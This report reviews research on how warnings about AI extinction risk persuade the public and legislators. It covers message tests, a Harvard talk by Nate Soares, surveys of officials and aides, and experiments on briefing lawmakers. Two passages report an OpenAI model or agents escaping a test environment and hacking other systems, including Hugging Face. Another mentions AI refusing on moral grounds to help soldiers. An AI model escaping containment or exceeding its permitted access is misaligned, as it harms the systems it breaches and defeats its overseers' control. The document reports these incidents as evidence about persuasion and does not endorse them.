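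Some tests exaggerate how persuasive a text is because they ask readers whether it changed their minds. Wilson, who calls for a mass movement for safe AI, had people read about catastrophic risks for an average of three minutes. Afterwards, 79 percent said that they had become more concerned. But readers can easily guess which answer the text's author hopes for, and they may not remember how concerned they were before reading.

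Results can be quite different when researchers ask for a probability before and after an argument. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a test of ten arguments for AI risk and one control argument. AI Impacts reports that in the first of its four polls, people lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe much more often than they raised it. Someone who had vaguely guessed 50 percent might lower the figure after seeing a specific argument with gaps. The arguments that raised estimates most described ordinary human processes getting out of hand, for example because change comes too fast. Arguments about dangerous new AI agents came next. The main poll had only about 45 people per argument, so the exact order may not mean much.

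### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics object to talk of extinction even if it persuades people. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal *Nature* that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for discussion of "actual risks" instead. These critics worry that people focused on a future takeover will pay less attention to biased software or fake videos.

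*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening sentences in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone. One group saw five headlines about existential risk, another saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

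Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised the belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points. With or without the headlines, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

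One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who saw the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all of them were false, about three would pass the usual 5 percent test by luck. After a correction for this, the drop was just short of significant. When they repeated the measurement with 4,800 new participants, the estimate was a rise of 0.11. Judging by the reported significance level, the true effect in that experiment was probably between a drop of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. Extinction stories therefore probably distract individual readers little, if at all.

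Talk of extinction could still distract parliaments, newsrooms and research funders from present harms, because their time and budgets are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't rule this out. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), such talk could distract if it is very abstract, deals only with future systems and openly plays down current problems. Speakers can easily avoid all three.

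### An evening at Harvard

Five headlines give only a weak version of the case for existential risk. In March 2026, an audience at Harvard heard a much fuller one from Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

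About 180 people attended the event, and Kestin and Soares could match answers from before and after it for 89 of them. The average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. How much people's estimates changed depended on how familiar they already were with the arguments.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average shift, in percentage points |
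|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The newcomers' shift of 12 points comes from nine people, who chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and moved up by about one range on average. The fall among experts comes from two people, so it is very weak evidence that the talk lowered experts' estimates. Still, it makes sense that newcomers moved most, because the arguments were new to them. Before the event, people who knew the arguments well gave much the same estimates as those who didn't.

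These people were unlike the general public. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A more sceptical audience might have shifted less, or it might have shifted more because fewer of its members agreed to begin with. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who were unimpressed were more likely to skip the second, the average overstates how much the audience shifted.

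There was also no control group. This matters less than it would in a study lasting months, because little else could have changed people's minds in an hour. But a control group that heard a different talk would have shown how much estimates move when people answer the same question twice. It could also have shown how many people raised their estimates because they felt they were expected to, a pressure that anonymous answers reduce but don't remove.

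Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk and has an obvious interest in showing that such talks work. But Kestin and Soares publish their questions and describe most of these weaknesses themselves, so there is no reason to doubt the numbers. The results show that a plain warning about extinction from AI can persuade interested listeners, at least while they are still in the room, but not that it would persuade people at a town hall meeting about electricity bills.

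### A contest between messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last.

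The test used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and the person chose the most and the least compelling. Everyone therefore saw each message three or four times, against different rivals. A simple way to score a message is

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown.

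A message that everyone always picked as the most compelling would score 1, and one that everyone always rejected would score −1. This method makes people choose between messages, which is an advantage over asking them to rate each one separately, because many people give everything a high rating.

But the scores don't measure how well the messages work in absolute terms. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores of all the messages average out to about zero, and some theme has to come last. Suppose 60 percent of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 50 percent after reading about extinction. The extinction message would lose, even though it persuaded half the population. It would also lose if the figures were 3 and 2 percent, when neither message would persuade many people.

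The test also didn't measure belief or action. People didn't estimate any risk before or after, and they had no chance to sign anything. They predicted what would move them, and those predictions may be wrong. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups give a reason to doubt the predictions about jobs. Participants cared a great deal about their work but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore worry people a lot without leading many of them to write to Congress.

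Three messages are also a small sample for a whole theme. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero. Existential risk might likewise have done better with other wording, although it did poorly in almost every demographic group. Its best result was fourth place out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

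Messages about jobs and children probably did best because people know someone who fears for a job, and focus group participants kept returning to Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots. Messages about children also had the most consistent scores, so campaigners probably don't need to worry much about the exact wording.

### Present harms first, or extinction plainly?

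Trippenbach and colleagues expect campaigns that start with present harms to help against existential risk too, because many of the same laws would address both. A scandal about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and clearer liability, which would also help reduce the risks from far more capable systems. They compare this to environmental policy, which brought together separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy.

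Focus groups from the summer of 2026 support this approach. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI as they listened. The script that worked began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to a recent incident, and only then raised catastrophe and regulation. Participants supported six measures, including a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If that holds for the wider public, campaigners can win support for those measures without persuading people that AI could cause extinction.

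Comparisons with other disasters can also put people off. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that many of those who disagreed thought other problems were more urgent, and just under a quarter rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Someone who thinks nuclear war is far more likely may object to the comparison but still support rules for AI.

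Advocates of stating the risk of extinction plainly can point out that most people accept the statement. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 59 percent of Americans agreed with it, as did 70 percent of voters in a July 2023 YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite. Agreeing with a survey statement commits people to nothing, but some lawmakers have gone further and signed a statement that names extinction. Together with the Harvard event and the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, the polls and signatures are good evidence that people can understand and believe a plain warning without caring less about present harms.

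Their best argument is that people worried about one harm from AI may demand a remedy for that harm alone. A mother who fears what a chatbot might tell her son has a reason to support age checks, but that fear gives her no reason to support a limit on the development of superintelligence. Once the age checks are law, she may consider the problem solved. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that their strategy could stall here, if parental controls calm the public without reducing the larger danger.

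An alliance built on present harms could also break apart. People who joined because AI threatens their jobs may leave if stopping AI development would cause a recession, which people who fear extinction would accept. A campaign that never mentioned extinction would have given the people worried about jobs no reason to stay.

Much of this dispute comes from different goals. Messages about present harms are probably enough to win support for safety testing, audits and protection of children, and they seem to appeal to more people. A halt to superintelligence would require large sacrifices, which voters seem unlikely to accept unless they believe the danger is extreme. Campaigners who want a halt will have to argue at some point that AI could cause extinction, even if they begin by talking about jobs.

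The evidence gives little support for leaving extinction out entirely. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages against each other, but a speech or an article can contain several. The script Engagious tested put present harms first and catastrophe later, and participants accepted both. A better test would randomly assign people to hear about present harms, extinction or both, and then count how many in each group signed a real petition for a law restricting the most powerful systems.

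### Who delivers the warning

Campaigners often point out that the people building AI are afraid of it. In July 2026, Engagious tried this with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August sessions, the researchers replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard the story. Many were horrified by it and no longer thought catastrophe was implausible.

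The researchers also changed other parts of the script, for example by acknowledging that the risks sound like science fiction, and they report no numbers, so this doesn't prove that the company heads were bad messengers. The story may have worked on its own merits, whether or not the earlier warnings were weak.

The test by AI Impacts gives another reason to doubt appeals to authority. The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. Trippenbach and colleagues likewise found that messages about concrete risks to jobs and children worked better than appeals to consensus.

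One explanation is that many people don't trust AI developers. In Trippenbach and colleagues' five-country survey, 42 percent thought developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 percent thought they did. When the head of an AI company warns about the technology, listeners may also wonder why the company is still building it. Some may conclude that the danger is exaggerated, or that the warning is a way to advertise the product's power.

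*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans view AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, so independent scientists may not be a safer choice of messenger. Respondents were most concerned that AI would have unintended consequences, which may hurt a researcher who promises that AI is safe more than one who warns that it isn't. Views of AI scientists were less politicised than views of climate scientists, which should help a speaker who wants to reach both parties. But a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults (2026) found that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, even though AI itself is not a polarised issue.

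People may listen more to someone they know. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research going back to the 1940s in which conversations with respected people in their communities influenced voters more than the mass media did. If the same is true of AI, a local teacher or union official might persuade more people than a famous computer scientist. To test this, researchers would have to give people identically worded warnings and vary only the name of the speaker.

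### How long a changed mind stays changed

Almost all of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of the message. Hoes and Gilardi questioned each person once, right after showing them the headlines. Hou and colleagues measured opinions twice in a single session, and Kestin and Soares did so twice in one evening. Kestin and Soares would struggle to find the same 89 people and question them again, because their Harvard survey was anonymous.

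Some of the effect will probably fade, because participants had just read or heard one side of the argument, often with nothing to compete with it. At home they hear from friends who find chatbots useful and from companies that promise cures for disease. But the effects of repeated warnings might also add up over time, a possibility that Hou and colleagues raise for the language people use about AI.

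Outside the laboratory, attention to warnings about extinction has been brief. Trippenbach and colleagues show that people rarely searched for "AI extinction" and that these searches peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on the number of searches.

Even so, polls suggest that people remember some of the message. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, far more Americans name AI as a possible cause of extinction than in 2022, while the level of concern in Pew's surveys has hardly changed since 2023. The two organizations asked different questions of different people, and events as well as campaigns influenced the answers. But people may well remember that AI could be dangerous long after their initial alarm has worn off.

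## What do lawmakers know and believe about AI risk?

Researchers do not seem to have asked a representative sample of members of Congress how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or even how much the possibility worries them. Legislators are hard to survey because they have little time and an opponent could use a careless answer in an advertisement. Researchers have had to rely on smaller surveys of local officials, state legislators, congressional aides, British members of parliament and national security specialists. Most of these surveys are about regulation rather than risk.

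### Officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz et al., 2025) provides the best comparison over time, though its latest data are now three years old. The researchers surveyed 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, so the gap between the parties probably narrowed.

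If both samples were random, the 18-point rise has a margin of error of about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the two samples were separate, so some of the rise could reflect who chose to answer once AI was in the news, rather than officials changing their minds.

Many of these officials wanted rules for AI even though they didn't feel they understood it. About half (52 percent) said they were not well enough informed to make decisions about it. British legislators were no more confident. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that in a YouGov poll, 44 percent of members of parliament were optimistic about AI, but only 23 percent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. These are self-assessments, and a legislator who has read a little may well feel more confident than one who has read a lot.

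### What 129 replies can show

In December 2021, before ChatGPT's release, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to all 7,355 state legislators in the United States (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026). Responses came from 129 offices in 44 states, a rate of about 2 percent. Sixty-five percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Asked to choose between two views, 73 percent called AI's social and ethical risks "a major concern", while the rest thought those risks would not be too difficult to address.

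If the 129 replies were a random sample, the 65 percent figure would have a margin of error of only about 8 points. The bigger problem is that 7,226 legislators didn't reply. If 2.4 percent of those who wanted to regulate at once answered the email, compared with 1.2 percent of everyone else, then only 48 percent of all state legislators wanted to regulate at once, even though 65 percent of those who replied did.

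Jacobson and her colleagues' sample closely matched all state legislators in sex, chamber and years in office. That is reassuring, but we can't tell from these traits who cares about AI. Republicans were overrepresented, making up 65 percent of the sample but 54 percent of all legislators.

The sample is more useful for finding large differences between the parties.

| Legislators' view, 2021 to 2022 | Democrats | Republicans |
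|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal regulation to lighter oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating jobs | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

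The survey included roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between the parties has a margin of error of up to 18 points. The gaps on formal regulation, police use and weapons are much larger than that and are probably real. The smaller gaps could be due to chance, but the parties could also have disagreed moderately on those questions. The survey therefore shows only that the parties were not far apart on AI's risks, not that they agreed.

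The legislators also ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them about AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, but both parties ranked academic researchers second on average for ethical and social questions.

### Newer surveys

The surveys from 2025 and 2026 are mostly quick polls by news outlets and research firms. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that 40 of the Ohio legislature's 132 members answered an anonymous poll in March 2026. That response rate of about 30 percent is far higher than a mass email gets. Most respondents used AI in their work and thought it made them more efficient. Only 10 percent saw AI mainly as a threat to jobs, and 3 percent thought people should avoid it.

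When asked who should regulate AI, 73 percent of the Democrats and 28 percent of the Republicans chose the federal government. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 73 percent is probably 11 people. The undecided responses are more informative. About a fifth of Democrats and a quarter of Republicans were undecided on who should regulate AI, and 38 percent of all respondents didn't know whether government should use more of it.

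Congressional aides draft bills and decide what their bosses read, so their views matter. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* describes a survey in which 57 percent of aides wanted a mix of federal and state rules for AI, with almost no difference between the parties, and 37 percent wanted federal rules alone. HillFaith doesn't give the number of respondents or the response rate, so it is hard to judge how reliable the result is.

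Aides have also doubted that Congress would do much about AI. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025) polled 85 senior aides, and a quarter thought Congress was likely to override state AI rules in 2026. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that 11 percent thought this Congress was likely to pass a federal framework for AI, while 43 percent expected it to pass protections for children online.

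These answers are forecasts about Congress rather than opinions about AI, and an aide who fears a catastrophe can still expect deadlock. But expecting deadlock can help cause it, because an aide with limited time has little reason to work on a bill that almost nobody thinks will pass.

### Specialists in national security

Only one of the recent surveys includes a direct question to officials about losing control of AI, and most of its respondents were not legislators. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 percent had worked for the US government, some in Congress.

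The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33 percent, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15 to 75 percent. But only one in four put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10 percent or more.

Many respondents must therefore think that AI could operate outside human control without causing a global catastrophe. They may have pictured, for example, a program that spreads through computer networks until engineers shut it down. When respondents ranked threats to national security, 72 percent put deliberate misuse by adversaries in their top three, while 39 percent included humans gradually ceding decisions to AI. That order resembles the American public's in the Quinnipiac poll.

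The organisers' summaries sound more alarming than the data. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying at the survey's launch event that respondents were "very confident that AI will operate outside of human control" within ten years. Their median estimate was 33 percent, which is serious but hardly shows confidence. The report also stresses that 61 percent of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe "at or above" the level they would accept. Someone who estimates a 2 percent risk and would accept 2 percent counts towards that figure.

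The respondents were also not typical officials. At least 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the survey. But they answered before the news that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, so that incident can't explain their concern. The survey is good evidence that loss of control is a respectable worry among officials who work on AI, but weak evidence of what legislators who don't work on AI believe.

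### Legislators in their own words

*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reposted by the office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a House subcommittee's roundtable on AI in April 2026. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, feared that Congress would fail to act and that there would be an emergency in ten years.

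Among the other members, one worried about federal workers typing sensitive data into chatbots, another about fake pornography, and a third about AI systems that might refuse on moral grounds to help soldiers kill. A Missouri Republican compared automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how a district could attract AI companies.

This was one meeting of people interested in the subject, so it can't show how common these views are. But it shows that by early 2026 a conservative legislator could ask about human destruction in front of colleagues without embarrassment. It also shows how hard it would be for such a group to agree on a law, because almost everyone was worried but, much like ordinary citizens, they were worried about different dangers.

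### A day in a legislator's office

Few legislators have time to work out which of these worries deserves the most attention. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) notes that when Donald Trump asked Congress for a federal AI law in spring 2026, members were also dealing with a war with Iran, the budget and a calendar shortened by the coming elections. Large bills often reach members only hours before a vote, according to the Washington Examiner, and most offices have far more work than they can handle.

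Constituents take up much of the rest. In a survey by the Institute for Democratic Engagement and Accountability (2025), about 21 percent of American adults said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. That would be around 55 million people, or some 125,000 per House seat. People exaggerate how active they are as citizens, so the true number is surely lower. But even a tenth of 125,000 would mean about 50 people every working day, for an office that can employ at most 18 permanent staff.

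Many of these people need something soon, such as a missing pension payment or a visa for a relative. Suppose Marta, the nurse, writes to her representative about understaffed hospitals and a campaigner writes about superintelligence. An aide can call the hospital, report back to Marta and probably win her vote. The campaigner will get a form letter, even if the aide finds the argument convincing.

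The aide is also likely to be young. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) puts the average age of the 12,000 congressional aides at 27. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains aides in AI policy, says many come to him with only the instruction "my boss wants to do something on AI". Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, which quotes him, reports that company-funded briefings often fill this knowledge gap, because the people who understand AI best tend to work for firms that can pay far more than Congress can.

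Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technology. Over 23 years, the office wrote some 750 reports for congressional committees, and a board split equally between the two parties oversaw its work. Republicans under Newt Gingrich abolished it in the 1990s to shrink the government. At the time it cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. A technology team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has since grown to more than 100 people. But Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team is only "better than nothing".

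Some offices borrow scientists instead. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff had spent nearly two decades at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory before becoming an AI adviser to Senator Mark Kelly in 2023. The senator's office interviewed Wagstaff on 15 August and made an offer three days later, and Wagstaff flew to Washington by the end of the month. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, the slides for a later talk, Wagstaff (2026) lists duties including analysing AI bills, thinking up new ones, meeting companies and constituents, teaching colleagues to use AI, and working on space and aviation law.

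One of the resulting bills, which Kelly and a Republican colleague introduced in July 2024, would have set up a national campaign to teach consumers what AI can and can't do. It didn't pass, and had to be reintroduced in the next Congress as part of a larger bill. So even an office with a specialist, a modest proposal and support from both parties could spend years on a bill without getting it passed.

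Wagstaff nevertheless came away admiring Congress. The slides call it "hungry for technical expertise" and report that one scientific programme had 36 fellows for about 90 openings. This is one person's experience, in an office interested enough in AI to hire an expert, and a scientist whom nobody consulted might describe Congress differently. But the unfilled openings suggest that a shortage of advisers limits what Congress knows at least as much as a lack of interest does.

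### Lawmakers who ask the machine

Legislators have also begun to consult AI itself. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the research firm Penta Group. In it, 27 percent said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025, which puts AI level with experts and web searches as a source. Six in ten used AI at least once a day (69 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of Democrats). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes lawmakers and aides using chatbots to prepare questions for hearings, sort constituents' mail and draft amendments.

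Using chatbots probably teaches legislators and their aides something about AI, including how often it makes mistakes. It may also make them less worried. An overworked aide is likely to think well of a tool that saves three hours a day. Frequent users among the public are more hopeful about AI, though this may be because enthusiasts use chatbots more. Nobody seems to have tested whether using chatbots changes legislators' views on regulation.

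### Do politicians reason better than citizens?

Politicians might judge risks better than voters do, because they make decisions for a living, can call on advisers, and can be punished by voters for their mistakes. A committee chair also has more reason than a single voter to get AI policy right, because the chair could change the law.

In 2018, Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues published experiments that compared the decisions of serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with those of ordinary citizens, to test whether politicians are less prone to common decision-making errors. The politicians did no better, and on some tasks they did worse. They were more inclined to keep funding a failing project because they had already spent money on it, and they stuck more closely to whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo.

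The politicians' willingness to take risks also depended heavily on wording. In the classic problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the certain option. When that option is worded as "400 people will die", most prefer the gamble, although the outcome is the same. A legislator might similarly react differently to "a 5 percent chance of catastrophe" and "a 95 percent chance that things turn out fine".

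The preference for the status quo matters more for AI. In a country with no law on advanced AI, the status quo is to do nothing, so a legislator may demand better evidence for passing a law than for going without one. Once such a law existed, the same preference would protect it.

Advisers can supply facts, but politicians can misread facts they don't like. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) showed 954 Danish politicians tables of how satisfied people were with two providers of a service, such as two schools, and asked which had done better. When the tables labelled one provider public and the other private, many politicians misread results that conflicted with their views on privatisation. Danish citizens made the same mistake. The researchers expected more evidence to correct this mistake, but politicians given more evidence relied even more on their prior attitudes.

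That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade a sceptical senator with more evidence. It may not fully apply to AI, because left and right had argued about privatisation for decades before the experiment, while most legislators have no such history with AI. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, the clear party gaps appeared where AI touched older disputes over policing, weapons and the role of government. Legislators may therefore be fairly open to evidence about loss of control, at least until it becomes a party issue.

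Legislators also respond to concrete cases. In 2019, Idaho considered a bill to open up the software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Despite theoretical arguments about what software might do, some members saw little need for the bill until a civil liberties lawyer described a lawsuit over an algorithm that the state had used for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Jacobson and colleagues report that this example interested legislators who had earlier opposed the bill, which eventually passed unanimously.

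None of these experiments tested a whole legislature. A politician answering a questionnaire has no opponent to point out errors, no aide to check the figures and no hearing in which to question a witness. A legislature can correct some of its members' mistakes, but it can also introduce errors of its own because it can deal with only a few problems at a time.

### Years of neglect, then a lurch

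The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner started from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality and built a theory of government around limited attention. In their account, legislators rarely lack information, since they constantly receive reports, letters and warnings about hundreds of problems. Committees can work on many of these problems in parallel, but party leaders and the full chamber must take up major issues more or less one at a time.

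Most problems therefore stay with a small group of specialists who make minor adjustments. A warning has to be strong enough to displace other issues on the agenda and then overcome the votes and vetoes that make any law hard to pass. A weaker warning produces no law at all, rather than a smaller one, and the problem keeps growing.

When an issue finally gets legislators' attention, they notice years of neglected evidence all at once. New committees claim the subject, newspapers cover it from new angles, and ambitious members compete to propose solutions. Policy can then change a lot quickly, sometimes by more than the problem warrants. Jones and Baumgartner call this pattern of neglect followed by rapid change "punctuated equilibrium", a term they borrowed from evolutionary biology.

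Suppose a problem grows by one unit a year. A perfectly attentive legislature would adjust the law by one unit every year. A legislature that doesn't act until the problem reaches eight units would change nothing for seven years, then adjust the law by eight units in the eighth. The average yearly change is the same, but citizens would see what looks like seven years of indifference followed by a sudden, large change.

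This gives the theory a prediction that researchers can check. If governments responded smoothly to many independent pressures, the yearly changes in policy should roughly follow a bell curve. If attention comes in bursts, there should be too many tiny changes, too many huge ones and too few in between. Statisticians measure this with

kurtosis = average of (change − mean)⁴ / [average of (change − mean)²]²,

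which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common. For the eight years above, the mean is 1, the average squared deviation is 7 and the average fourth power is 301, so the kurtosis is 301/49, or about 6. Jones and Baumgartner examined decades of yearly changes in American federal spending and found the same shape, with most programmes barely moving in a typical year and a few rising or falling enormously.

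The rise in AI bills in the American states looks like the start of such a burst. State legislators introduced nearly 150 AI-related bills from 2019 to 2022, according to a count that Jacobson and colleagues cite. Partway through 2026, legislators in 48 states had already introduced 1,346 that year, according to Transformer. That is more than 30 times the earlier yearly rate, although the two counts may define an AI bill differently.

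AI also changed a great deal in those years, so even a legislature that had paid full attention throughout would have introduced more bills. Legislators can also introduce bills very easily. Only 19 of the bills aimed specifically at AI became law between 2019 and 2022, and most of them set up studies, built expertise or encouraged the industry.

The theory is also hard to test on a single issue, because it is consistent both with Congress ignoring AI for another five years and with Congress passing a sweeping law next spring. Jones and Baumgartner can explain why a long silence doesn't necessarily mean that legislators have rejected a warning, but they can't predict when the silence will end or whether the resulting law will be good.

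## Do briefings and seminars change what lawmakers do?

People who want legislators to act on AI usually start by informing them by email, in private briefings or at seminars. Researchers have tested all three on serving politicians. The results are easy to misread because success meant a click on a link in one experiment and a change in what a government did in another.

### An email about AI

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021 and invite them to a webinar. Some offices, chosen at random, received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others received neutral information with a fact sheet. A control group received only some background on the think tank and a link to its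 website.

The researchers counted an office as engaged if somebody there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control group and stories raised it by 34 percent, so the two worked about equally well. Whether the email stressed technological competition or ethics also made no difference.

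Those are relative increases, which can sound larger than they are. If 10 percent of the control group engaged, expert information raised the share to 12.8 percent and stories raised it to 13.4 percent. If only 2 percent did, the shares rose to 2.6 and 2.7 percent.

A click is also weak evidence of how a lawmaker will vote. An aide may have clicked, and clicking didn't require anyone to take a position or annoy a colleague. A story can also hold legislators' attention without winning their agreement. *When Tried and True Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021) reports that stories about childcare could weaken state legislators' support for public investment in it.

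Legislatures with more staff and money engaged more, as Schiff and Schiff point out, although they need outside help least. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws also engaged more, which is more encouraging for campaigners.

### Fifteen minutes on a real bill

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist whom Grossmann (2022) interviewed in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, measured something closer to a vote. As a doctoral student, Zelizer worked as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in military veterans in a southern state. In 2015 he briefed 76 legislators on real bills, using a one-page summary of each bill and about 15 minutes of conversation. Each legislator was briefed on about four of the 16 bills, picked at random.

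Zelizer then checked whether the legislators cosponsored the bills, publicly adding their names in support. They did so in 8.1 percent of the 912 cases without a briefing and 13.5 percent of the 304 cases with one, a difference of 5.4 percentage points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. A bill gained roughly one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed on it.

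Some of the information also spread between legislators, who shared offices in this state. In a later analysis that included a second experiment, briefing a legislator affected their office mate about 60 percent as much as it affected the legislator. Their assistants sat together and talked all day, which probably helped.

The briefings mostly affected legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. Cosponsorship rose from about 5 to 11 percent among legislators with an average record of supporting those bills, but hardly changed among the least supportive. The briefings seem to have helped sympathetic legislators act on their views more than they changed opponents' minds.

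The briefings warned legislators about a serious drafting error in one bill. The sponsor later corrected the error, but only about 76 percent of the briefed legislators voted for the bill, compared with 93 percent of those who hadn't heard about the error. A single bill is weak evidence, but it suggests that a warning can affect legislators' votes even after the problem is fixed.

Winning cosponsors often wasn't enough. One of the bills failed because it cost money, even though hardly anyone could object to its aim of letting students in military training keep a state scholarship for longer.

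### Who does the briefing

In 2016 researchers returned to the same legislature to test whether it matters who briefs lawmakers. A disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed some legislators, while a staff member gave others the same information (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, *The Limits of Lobbying*, 2023). The veteran knew the legislature well and met nearly everyone on his list, but his briefings had no detectable effect.

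The staff member's apparent effect was much larger, but much of it was due to chance. Legislators cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills they had discussed with the staff member, compared with 16.3 percent in the control group. However, the staff member had happened to get more than a fair share of two popular bills. After the researchers allowed for this, the effect fell to 4.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6, so it could easily be zero. Camp and colleagues are too confident that the staff member's briefings worked, although Zelizer's earlier result makes it fairly likely that they did.

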